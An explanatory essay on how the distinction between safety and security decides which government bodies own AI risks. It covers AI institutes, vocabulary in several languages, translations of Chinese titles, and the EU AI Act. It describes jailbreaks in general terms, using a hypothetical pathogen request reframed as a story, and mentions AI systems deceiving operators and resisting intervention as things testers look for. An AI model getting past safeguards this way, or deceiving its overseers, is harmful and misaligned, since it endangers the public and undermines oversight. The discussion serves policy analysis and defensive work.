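# How the distinction between safety and security decides which institutions own AI risk

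## What safety and security mean, and which public bodies handle each

Governments use the words safety and security to sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and to decide which public body deals with each. In engineering, safety means protection against unintended harm, such as accidents, faults or behaviour that the designers did not foresee, while security means protection against intended harm, such as attacks, theft or sabotage. Aviation and nuclear power developed separate rules and expertise for each long before chatbots became a concern. In aviation, inspectors enforce maintenance standards, while other people screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors.

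AI fits this arrangement badly because the same program can malfunction, be compromised by an attacker, or be used as a weapon. Governments have still had to assign responsibility for it. Since 2023, several have created AI institutes, which are government bodies that test and study advanced AI systems. Each government had to choose its institute's name, tasks, and parent ministry or agency.

### The engineers' distinction

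*System Safety*, a reference article for systems engineers by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, describes safety in the most general sense as freedom from harm. The engineering discipline has the narrower job of reducing hazards that can lead to a mishap of expected severity and predicted probability. This assumes that mishaps happen at some rate. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick, but they can't estimate in the same way how often a saboteur will jam it, because the saboteur chooses when to act.

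An example in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) shows why accidental and deliberate harm need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message m with a checksum S = CRC(m), a short number calculated from the message with a public formula. Bob receives m′, which may differ from m, and checks whether CRC(m′) = S. If noise on the line has changed the message, the check will almost always fail, so the checksum is a good safety measure. It is worthless as a security measure, because Eve can intercept the message, write a new one, compute its checksum with the same formula and send both, and Bob's check will pass. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that only Alice and Bob hold.

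In practice, the terms are used less consistently than this. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. One tradition of safety engineering, which began in the US defence industry after the Second World War, counts any loss as a safety matter, whether or not someone intended it. The strongest example for this approach is Stuxnet, the computer worm that made Iranian centrifuges spin too fast, because a mechanical limit on the spin rate protects a centrifuge equally well against a worm and a confused operator.

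That point is fair for hardware, but it applies less to institutions, because responding to an attack takes different work from responding to an accident. After an attack, somebody has to find the attacker, and often has to keep the weakness secret. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a nuclear example. US officials deciding what to share with other countries often found safety techniques easier to transfer, since information about nuclear security could expose vulnerabilities in their own systems.

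### Narrow and broad "AI safety"

Writers on AI use "safety" both in the engineers' narrow sense and in a broad one that includes deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the broad sense. Its glossary defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code.

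The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made nearly the same distinction. AI safety covered harms that "could be deliberate or accidental", and AI security meant protecting AI systems from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal from them. Deliberate acts can therefore fall under either definition. A terrorist who consults a chatbot poses a safety problem, while a thief who copies the chatbot's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, poses a security problem.

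American funders and standard-setters have kept closer to the narrow sense. The National Science Foundation's grant programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. The defence research agency DARPA funded that kind of work under another programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI and recommends its cybersecurity framework as the reference for security.

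Qi and colleagues, who collected these American examples, worry that a law's advocates and its writers may understand "safety" differently. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these include defence against attackers, but policymakers who know the narrow sense may leave attackers out. Chinese and Russian have one word for both safety and security, so the chance of misunderstanding is different in those languages. Medical devices offer a precedent. Manufacturers already worked under risk-management rules for safety, yet the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to ensure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed legislation on it in 2022.

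### Two frameworks for telling them apart

Lin and colleagues want to return to the narrow sense. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (they cannot alter the system) and availability (they cannot shut it down). On their account, a security problem requires an asset worth attacking, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

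The two fields therefore use different methods. Safety researchers train models on human feedback, test them in unfamiliar conditions, study their inner workings, and build shutdown mechanisms. Security researchers clean inputs, train models on hostile examples, restrict access, and vet the suppliers of data and software.

The word "unintended" is ambiguous, though, when the people involved have different intentions. When a criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious code, the criminal intends the harm but the developer does not. Lin and colleagues place deliberate misuse under security, but their formal definition covers only attacks on the AI system. It therefore excludes a criminal who makes a plain request to a model without safeguards, because that request is not an attack on the system.

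Qi and colleagues define safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The threats that each field has usually studied also differ in intent, though some cases are unclear. Casual users, for example, sometimes give a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. A security breach can also cause a safety failure, as when someone takes over a self-driving car and it crashes.

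Their framework also has a mathematical part, which is important for testing. L(θ, x) denotes the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with settings θ behaves on input x.

- **Safety:** collect the inputs that users are likely to send, and look for the θ that makes the *average* of L(θ, x) as small as possible.
- **Security:** assume that an opponent picks x, and look for the θ that makes the *largest* L(θ, x) as small as possible.

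A flaw that ordinary users trigger once in a million attempts barely changes a model's average failure rate, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can trigger it every time. Safety tests therefore tend to measure how often a model fails, whereas one working attack can be enough to discredit a security defence. The same model can do well on a safety test and badly on a security test without either tester having made a mistake.

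### Five classes of AI risk

Official lists divide the dangers of AI in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three groups: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The UK government named four areas for testing in 2023. Combining the lists gives five classes, which are enough to follow a risk from one institution to another:

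- **Malfunction.** The system does not work as its developer or user intended. It invents facts, writes faulty code or gives misleading advice.
- **Misuse.** A person uses the system for a hostile or criminal purpose, such as writing malware or developing a biological weapon.
- **Loss of control.** The system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it.
- **Attacks on the AI system.** Someone steals the model, plants false examples in its training data, or hides instructions in text that the system will read.
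- **Social harms.** The system treats some groups unfairly, or its wide use damages privacy or trust in institutions, often with no single incident to point to.

If risks are sorted by intent, malfunctions and most social harms are safety matters, while misuse and attacks on the AI system are security matters. The British definition of 2023, however, puts misuse under safety. Loss of control counts as safety in both academic frameworks because no human intends the harm. But the abilities that the British institute proposed to look for included deceiving human operators and adapting to their attempts to intervene. Anyone who tests for deception has to reason as if facing an opponent, as security engineers do.

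### The bodies that may receive a risk

A government can first look to its existing bodies to handle these risks. A cybersecurity agency issues guidance, receives reports of vulnerabilities and helps organisations through attacks. For example, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre has responded to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) by telling organisations to review their security controls and their methods for detecting and containing malicious activity. Such an agency is well suited to dealing with attacks on AI systems, but not with biased hiring software.

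Intelligence agencies have secret knowledge of weapons and hostile states. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. This secrecy means outsiders can check little of the work.

A standards and measurement body such as NIST writes definitions, test methods and voluntary frameworks. NIST also hosts the US AI institute, CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. A science ministry has research money, computing power and ties to universities. Britain's science ministry housed the UK AI institute until July 2026, when the government's *Machinery of Government changes* split up the ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister.

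In the European Union, national market surveillance authorities check whether products on sale comply with product law, and they can order companies to correct or withdraw those that don't. They need a product, a legal requirement and a company to address, so they are better suited to dealing with defective systems than anonymous attackers.

A public body *owns* a risk when it holds at least one of four formal powers over it: getting access to information, testing, setting rules, or responding to incidents. A body can own a risk in this sense and still have little control over it. Testing was a core task of the British institute of 2023, but the institute relied on access that companies had pledged and on voluntary channels for information. According to its founding paper, it was "not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. If it found a dangerous flaw in a model,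 it had no power of its own to stop the release. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which the institute published after changing its name to the AI Security Institute, still describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Whether a danger is called a safety or a security problem can influence how AI systems are tested, through a series of decisions. Lawmakers or ministers put the chosen word into a legal text, with or without defining it. The text gives a public body its mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. If the body is new, the government places it inside a host body, an existing ministry, agency or laboratory, and it takes on the host's staff and secrecy rules. The staff then choose their evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Any of these decisions may depend only weakly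 on the one before. Ministers may choose a host for its budget, or write the text around an agency that already wants the job, in which case the choice of institution determines the word.

### One jailbreak, two routes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the chatbot refuses. The user then puts the same request in a short story about a scientist, and the chatbot answers in detail. This is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a system's safeguards. The table shows how the bodies above would handle this case in a hypothetical country that has all of them.

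| Step | As a safety failure | As a security breach |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The chatbot produced dangerous content | An attacker defeated a safeguard |
| Legal text | Product or AI law that limits harm to the public | Cybersecurity law that requires resistance to attack |
| Mandate | Measure the harm, check the product | Collect vulnerability reports, coordinate repairs |
| Host body | Market surveillance authority, or an institute in a science ministry or standards body | Cybersecurity agency, with intelligence agencies if a hostile state or terrorist group is behind it |
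| Test | How often do dangerous answers appear, and how much do they help a novice? | Can a skilled attacker get past the safeguard even once? |
| Response | Order the developer to correct or withdraw the product | Have the bypass closed, warn others, look for the attacker |

Researchers disagree about whether to judge jailbreaks by the standards of safety or security. Qi and colleagues report that critics of jailbreak research consider a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice too naive and impractical to pose a real hazard. The security reply is that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a failure even if the answer is useless, and that practice on weak models prepares defenders for strong ones. The critics' premise has become harder to defend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025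 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

The jailbreak can also fall outside both safety and security mandates. A body with a narrow safety mandate may decline it because the user meant harm. A cybersecurity agency may decline it because nobody broke into a computer or read a protected file. Something similar happens inside companies. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting risks of abuse that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff may reroute reports between it and the older Security Bug Bounty "depending on scope and ownership". The new programme excludes jailbreaks, so the pathogen prompt would need a third, private programme. OpenAI (2026) raised that programme's reward to $50,000 in July, but pays the full sum only for a "universal" jailbreak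 that defeats a predefined set of biosafety questions.

Elsewhere, people who find a flaw may have no way to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% provided no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

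Government testers have begun to apply security methods to AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure, the established procedure for reporting software flaws, to AI safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon has summarised government tests of OpenAI's products. America's CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biosecurity safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The word "vulnerability" therefore now covers both flaws that would interest any cybersecurity agency and ways of getting a model to help with pathogens.

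Whether a harm is classed as a safety or a security problem may also decide who pays for it. US law is unsettled here, but Qi and colleagues think a company with no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and users broke through anyway, a court might find the causal link to the company broken. A developer therefore has a reason to blame the pathogen answer on an attack, and a victim to blame it on a defective product.

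## How languages separate or merge the two words

The definitions so far come from English texts, and English has an everyday word for each idea. Many governments write their AI policy in languages that don't. Chinese is one example, as *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, correctly notes. The paper also calls English "one of the few languages that differentiates between safety and security", but French, Japanese and Korean have two words as well, though none of them divides the meanings exactly as English does.

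| Language | Everyday word or words | Example for accidents | Example for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Sicherheit | Betriebssicherheit (operational safety) | Informationssicherheit (information security) |
| Spanish | seguridad | seguridad vial (road safety) | seguridad nacional (national security) |
| Italian | sicurezza | sicurezza sul lavoro (workplace safety) | sicurezza nazionale (national security) |
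| Russian | bezopasnost | bezopasnost dorozhnogo dvizheniya (road safety) | gosudarstvennaya bezopasnost (state security) |
| Chinese | anquan (安全) | shipin anquan (food safety) | guojia anquan (national security) |
| French | sécurité, sûreté | sécurité routière (road safety) | sûreté aéroportuaire (airport security) |
| Japanese | anzen, sekyuriti | kōtsū anzen (traffic safety) | jōhō sekyuriti (information security) |
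| Korean | anjeon, boan | saneop anjeon (industrial safety) | jeongbo boan (information security) |

### Languages with one everyday word

Speakers of the first five languages make the distinction by adding another word. Germany has a Betriebssicherheitsverordnung, which regulates work equipment such as lifts and pressure vessels, and a Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, which deals with hackers and is called the Federal Office for Information Security in English. Both German names contain Sicherheit, and a German reader can tell which kind is meant from the rest of the name. Spain's Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear supervises reactors, and its Consejo de Seguridad Nacional advises the prime minister on threats to the state. The Spanish names differ only in the adjective, while in English they are translated as the Nuclear Safety Council and the National Security Council.

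Adding a word to distinguish safety from security works well when the added word suggests one kind of danger. "Road" suggests accidents and "state" suggests enemies. "Nuclear" suggests both, so nuclear specialists had to invent more precise terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes in six languages and needs a separate term in each for protection against theft and sabotage. Its Spanish and Russian terms, *seguridad física nuclear* and *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost*, add the word "physical". In Chinese it uses *he anbao* for nuclear security and *he anquan* for nuclear safety. German regulators use *Sicherung*, a close relative of *Sicherheit*, for nuclear security.

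Adding "AI" to a word that means both safety and security, like adding "nuclear", does not show which sense is intended. The German KI-Sicherheit and the Chinese rengong zhineng anquan (AI anquan) can each cover a model malfunctioning, a criminal using it or a spy stealing it, and the reader has to tell from context which is meant.

Italians sometimes borrow the two English words. In June 2017 a panic in a Turin square injured more than 1,500 people watching a football final. Italy's chief of police then issued a circular on public events that used the words "safety" and "security" in English. It put exits, crowd limits and medical help under safety, put policing and intelligence under security, and split the work between different bodies. Italian officials evidently had no trouble with the distinction, even though their own language has one word for both.

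### French nuclear law

French has two words, but sécurité often means safety and sûreté often means security. Lorino (2024) explains in a footnote to *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France* that malicious acts generally come under sûreté and accidents under sécurité, but that the nuclear field reverses this. Aviation follows the general rule. The EU's aviation safety agency is the Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne, while the EU's 2008 regulation on protecting aircraft from attack concerns the sûreté de l'aviation civile. In French, sûreté therefore covers both an airport screener's search for weapons and a reactor inspector's search for faulty pumps.

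Lorino's reversal is a good first approximation. The legal definitions are more awkward, because one term contains the other. They go back to *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (2006) and now stand in article L. 591-1 of the Environment Code. ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority, gave an English version in its annual report for 2024:

- **Sûreté nucléaire**, "nuclear safety", is the set of technical and organisational measures that operators and authorities adopt "with a view to preventing accidents or limiting their effects". It covers the design, construction, operation, shutdown and dismantling of nuclear installations, and the transport of radioactive substances.
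- **Sécurité nucléaire**, "nuclear security", comprises nuclear safety, radiation protection, the prevention and combating of malicious acts, and civil protection after an accident.

Under these definitions, a faulty cooling pump is a matter of both sûreté and sécurité, and action against a saboteur is a matter of sécurité. An English reader who expects two separate fields will misread "sécurité".

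*Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (2024) has since widened the definition of sûreté, adding to its purposes the protection of human health and the environment more generally. Read alone, the added words don't exclude harm from sabotage. But the division of work stayed the same, which is a reason not to infer an agency's tasks from a definition.

That division appears in ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026). France created ASNR in January 2025 by merging its nuclear authority, ASN, with most of ASN's technical support institute. ASNR supervises sûreté and radiation protection. The ecology minister is responsible for protection against malicious acts and relies on a senior defence and security official, the HFDS. The HFDS drafts the rules, grants authorisations and carries out inspections, with help from the armed forces minister.

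When the regulator, ASNR, describes the HFDS's work, it uses sécurité nucléaire in the IAEA's sense, which covers malicious acts, and notes in brackets that this is narrower than the statutory sense in article L. 591-1. The note is easy to miss, and a translator who omits it leaves the reader with two incompatible descriptions of French nuclear security, one in the statute and one from the regulator.

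A word-for-word translation is especially misleading for the Haut Comité pour la transparence et l'information sur la sécurité nucléaire. "High Committee for Transparency and Information on Nuclear Security" sounds like a contradiction, because governments keep most information about guards and defences secret. The French name makes sense because the 2006 law's definition of *sécurité nucléaire* includes reactor accidents and radiation, and the law gives the public a right to reliable and accessible information about it. Lorino lists plant operators, trade unions, associations and members of parliament among the committee's members. "Nuclear safety" would give English readers a better idea of much of the committee's work, even though it is the standard translation of *sûreté nucléaire*.

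### Japanese, Korean and the claim about English

The Japanese word anzen is written with the same characters as the Chinese anquan, and it is the normal word for safety at work or on the road. For attacks on computers, officials use sekyuriti, borrowed from English. But national security is anzen hoshō, roughly "the guarantee of anzen", so anzen also covers protection from hostile states. Japan's AI institute is called the AI Sēfuti Insutityūto, which spells the English words "Safety Institute" in Japanese script instead of using anzen.

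Korean comes closer to the English pair. Anjeon covers industrial and food safety, boan covers airport and computer security, and a third word, anbo, covers national security. An English text that moves from "computer security" to "national security" seems to stay on one subject, but the Korean translation uses a different word for each.

Words written with the same characters can differ in meaning. Korean boan, which means security, and Japanese hoan are the same word in origin (保安). But Japan's Kōzan Hoan Hō is a law about accidents in mines, and its English title is the Mine Safety Act. Someone who translated hoan by analogy with Korean would call it a mine security law.

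This comparison contradicts the Center for AI Policy's claim as stated. French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic all have two words in official use. In Arabic, for example, the IAEA uses amān for safety and amn for security. These languages are a small sample, included because governments or international bodies use them, so they can't show how rare the distinction is worldwide. They do show that a language with two words may still divide the meanings differently than English does, and French divides them differently in two industries.

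The claim also confuses having separate words with being able to tell the ideas apart. Qi and colleagues noted that Chinese and Russian have a single word for both, and they were concerned about misunderstanding. That is a weaker point than saying that speakers of those languages don't distinguish accidents from attacks, which the compounds in the table refute.

### One AI law in five languages

The EU's AI Act is a good place to compare vocabularies, because the same rules exist in 24 official languages and every version has equal legal force. One of its key terms is "safety component", which helps to decide whether an AI system counts as high-risk. These are the terms in five versions:

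| Version | Safety component | Cybersecurity | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | safety component | cybersecurity | national security |
| French | composant de sécurité | cybersécurité | sécurité nationale |
| German | Sicherheitsbauteil | Cybersicherheit | nationale Sicherheit |
| Italian | componente di sicurezza | cibersicurezza | sicurezza nazionale |
| Spanish | componente de seguridad | ciberseguridad | seguridad nacional |

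Only the English version changes the noun. The French translators could have used sûreté for one of the three terms, but they used the same word for all three. French lawyers reading this law therefore have to rely on definitions, as German lawyers do because their language has only one word.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction may endanger people or property. The preamble adds that a system intended only for convenience or better performance has no safety function.

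The second test clearly concerns accidents. The first is less clear, because the definition does not restrict where the risk comes from. For example, an AI camera that watches a factory gate for armed intruders is meant to reduce a risk to people's safety, but the harm would be intentional. The English word "safety" may make a reader think of machine guards and exclude the camera, whereas the German "Sicherheitsbauteil" and the French "composant de sécurité" do not encourage that reading. In every language version, whether the camera is covered depends on the rest of the law.

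The preamble to the original Act addresses part of this problem by stating, in a passage on critical infrastructure, that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. This clarification is useful in English but close to essential in German, where a part that provides Cybersicherheit would otherwise look like an obvious example of a Sicherheitsbauteil.

Cybersecurity causes less trouble because the prefix "cyber" marks it in all five languages. The European Union could therefore use the term to link two laws in 2026. High-risk AI systems that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on secure digital products, now also count as complying with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

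Small differences between versions remain. The amending law bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Its preamble lists ways for developers to prevent this, including "safe prompt design and output controls". In the French version, the European Union's *Train de mesures omnibus numérique sur l'IA* (2026), the phrase is "conception sécurisée des invites et des contrôles des réponses générées". *Sécurisé* usually means made secure, as of a website or a building, so the French phrase tends to suggest resistance to attack. It also applies the adjective to the design of the output controls, whereas the English phrase may apply "safe" only to prompt design.

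This probably matters little, because the phrase is one example in a list and the preamble expects safeguards to cope with foreseeable misuse and with people who try to get around them. The English text calls those safeguards "technical safety measures", so its drafters were using "safety" broadly, to include protection from deliberate harm. When language versions conflict on something that matters, the EU's Court of Justice compares them and considers the law's purpose and structure rather than simply following the English.

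### Chinese titles in English

Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, so a translator into English has to choose between them. The survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* looks for Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI institutes. It often avoids the choice by writing "safety/security" in its translations of Chinese titles.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has translated *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", both ways in the titles of its AI documents. In February 2024 it issued a technical document on generative AI with the official English title *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation with "Safety" in the title. Seven months later TC260 released a framework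 for managing AI risks and chose "Safety" for its own English title, *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

The contents of the two documents give little reason to classify them separately, even though one has "security" in its official English title and the other has "safety". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the "security" requirements include tests for bias, privacy violations and political control over generated content. The "safety" framework covers bias, misinformation, cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

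*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2021 Chinese paper, covers what English-speaking researchers would call AI safety. One of its authors is Wen Gao, the director of a major state-backed AI laboratory. According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, the paper discusses an AI system that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, with catastrophe as the default result unless people take enough countermeasures. The English title uses the word "security", which suggests hackers or national defence, so someone searching for Chinese work on AI safety could miss it.

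Context often helps translators choose between the two words. Sheehan's example is a policy document that the Chinese Communist Party's leadership issued in July 2024. The Party's official English version calls to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a plan for a regulatory regime than the official wording, which suggests a general aim. Both translations use "safety", which Sheehan thinks is correct because of the clause's position in the document.

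The reference to AI appears in a subsection on public security, after passages on food and drug safety and biological threats, and immediately after a call for stronger cybersecurity. The Chinese text uses "anquan" for all of these, but the official translators wrote "safety" for food, "biosafety and biosecurity" for the single term "shengwu anquan", "security" for computer networks and "safety" again for AI. Sheehan concludes from the surrounding topics that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public rather than political content, which the document covers elsewhere.

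Even so, the context did not make clear which threats the Party had in mind. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, pointed to the dangers of large models and called for research on "frontier safety technology". Addressing these two sets of concerns would be very different jobs for a regulator, even if Chinese had separate words for safety and security.

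### Mistaken mandates and false agreement

Poor translations most often do harm by misleading readers about the scope of somebody's mandate. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to complete anquan evaluations. Sheehan found that these evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. A foreign official who read "safety evaluation" might instead expect a test for accidents or dangerous abilities.

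Tests labelled anquan can cover more than censorship, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all as that. FlagEval, a testing platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a category for "safety and values". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that it checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Communist Party), but also whether it produces material for cyberattacks or discloses private information. A British or American institute looking for a partner would need to ask for the list of tests, because the label covers both tests it could work on and tests it would refuse.

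In 2009, the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which include China and Russia, signed an agreement on "international information security". English-speaking engineers use "information security" to mean protecting data and computers, but the agreement also counts as a threat the spread of information that harms another state's political system or culture. Although the title is translated accurately word for word, someone who read only the title would misunderstand what the signatories had agreed to.

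AI diplomacy has so far produced few obligations that such differences could affect. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in 2023 with 28 other parties, including the United States, but as Sheehan points out, the declaration placed no new requirements on them. If a later treaty required each country to run "AI safety tests" before a model's release, and the Chinese version said anquan, China could test for political content and believe it had complied. Another party could object that it had never agreed to count such tests. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that terms have the same meaning in each authentic text, and requires interpreters to reconcile any difference in light of the treaty's purpose. That would be hard if the parties had never shared a purpose. Listing the required tests would expose the disagreement before anyone signed.

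All these errors occur in translation. The claim that a language shapes its speakers' institutions is much stronger, because officials normally know what they mean in their own language. Supporting it would require evidence that a ministry received a task because of the word. Nuclear regulation does not easily provide such evidence. France has two words and gives accidents and malicious acts to different authorities, but a hearing record of the French Assemblée nationale describes this as an exception, because nearly all of ASN's counterparts abroad also supervised protection against intrusions and cyberattacks. They include the American and British regulators, which handle both even though English also has two words.

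## Legal definitions that select a regulator: the EU AI Act

Each country wrote its own nuclear law, so it is hard to tell what difference a definition made. The European Union's AI Act allows a better comparison because all 27 member states have to apply the same definitions, which help decide which public body gets power over an AI system. Member states still picked different kinds of authorities, which suggests that the wording of a law does not settle who owns a risk. Italy picked its cybersecurity agency, Germany its regulator of telephone and electricity networks, and Spain a new agency for AI.

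The Act is a safety law partly because of the limits on the EU's powers. The EU treaties let it harmonise rules for the single market but leave national security to the member states. The Act's original text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), therefore rests mainly on the treaty article about the single market. It excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. In an introductory note titled *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes that the main gaps the EU wanted to fill concerned harm to people's health and safety and risks to their fundamental rights. The EU's powers would have been a weaker basis for a law that called these same dangers "security".

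### How EU product law works

The EU has regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices in roughly the same way for decades:

1. Legislators write essential requirements. These set a goal, such as a control system that stays safe when a part fails, and leave the engineering open.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for technical standards. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, it counts as a harmonised standard. A manufacturer that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.
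3. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment before sale. For many products it may do this alone. For some riskier ones it needs a notified body, a testing organisation that a public notifying authority has approved.
4. Once the product is on sale, market surveillance authorities take over. Besides ordering corrections, withdrawals and recalls, they can demand documents, enter business premises, buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart.

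The AI Act copies all of this for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 74, the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance applies to AI, and the word "product" in that regulation includes every AI system the Act covers. The law therefore treats a program that ranks job applicants as a product, just as it treats a lift.

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, biometrics, policing and border control. Relying on technical standards suits lifts better than hiring, because standards committees have long experience of deciding how quickly a machine must stop but hardly any of deciding how much discrimination a recruitment program may produce.

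### An AI part in a machine

Suppose a company builds a circular saw for furniture factories. A camera films the table, and a machine-learning model stops the blade when it detects a hand. The maker intends the model to protect people, so the model is a "safety component" under Article 3(14) of the Act.

The same saw might contain another model that adjusts the feed speed to save electricity. The European Union's amendment of July 2026, known as the digital omnibus, exempts systems used only to improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. If a wrong feed speed could throw wood at the operator, the model is a safety component. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determines its intended purpose, so without this limit a provider could avoid the high-risk class by describing its product carefully.

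A safety component is high-risk only if the product also has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment for reasons that include health and safety. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires such an assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The hand detector's classification may therefore depend on whether a model counts as self-evolving if its maker stops training it before it leaves the factory. Manufacturers have an interest in arguing that it doesn't.

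Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of Annex I, which lists the product laws that apply alongside the AI Act's own requirements. The omnibus moved it to Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the saw's maker can follow the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

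The inspectors who already check saws therefore remain responsible for the saw. In Germany, most of these inspectors work for the federal states, the Länder. Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), lets them ask an AI competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, for help with complex decisions. The federal institute for occupational safety also contributes specialist knowledge. On 10 June, four weeks before the EU signed the amendment, a committee of the German parliament reworded both clauses to cover machinery after its move, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

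If someone hacks the saw and disables the hand detector, machinery inspectors keep the case even though the harm is intentional. They keep it because the Machinery Regulation, a safety law, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders that would create a hazard. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has separately required makers of digital products to notify cybersecurity bodies of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.

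### Faults and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their life. The article separates accidents from attacks almost exactly as engineers do:

- **Robustness** is resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A system that continues to learn after sale must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs become its future inputs.
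- **Cybersecurity** is resilience to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it works. The article mentions poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

The EU AI Act distinguishes safety from security, but Article 15 gives responsibility for both to the same market surveillance authority. If a medical scanner misses tumours, the authority has the same powers whether the cause is a worn sensor or a poisoned data set.

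The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is hard to apply to jailbreaks. A paying customer has permission to use a chatbot, but not to bypass its safeguards. If the customer counts as unauthorised, the jailbreak is a cybersecurity failure under Article 15. If not, a regulator could still treat it as a lack of robustness, since the article lists interaction with people as a source of error. The provider would need to fix the problem either way, but the engineers who test for it would follow different standards.

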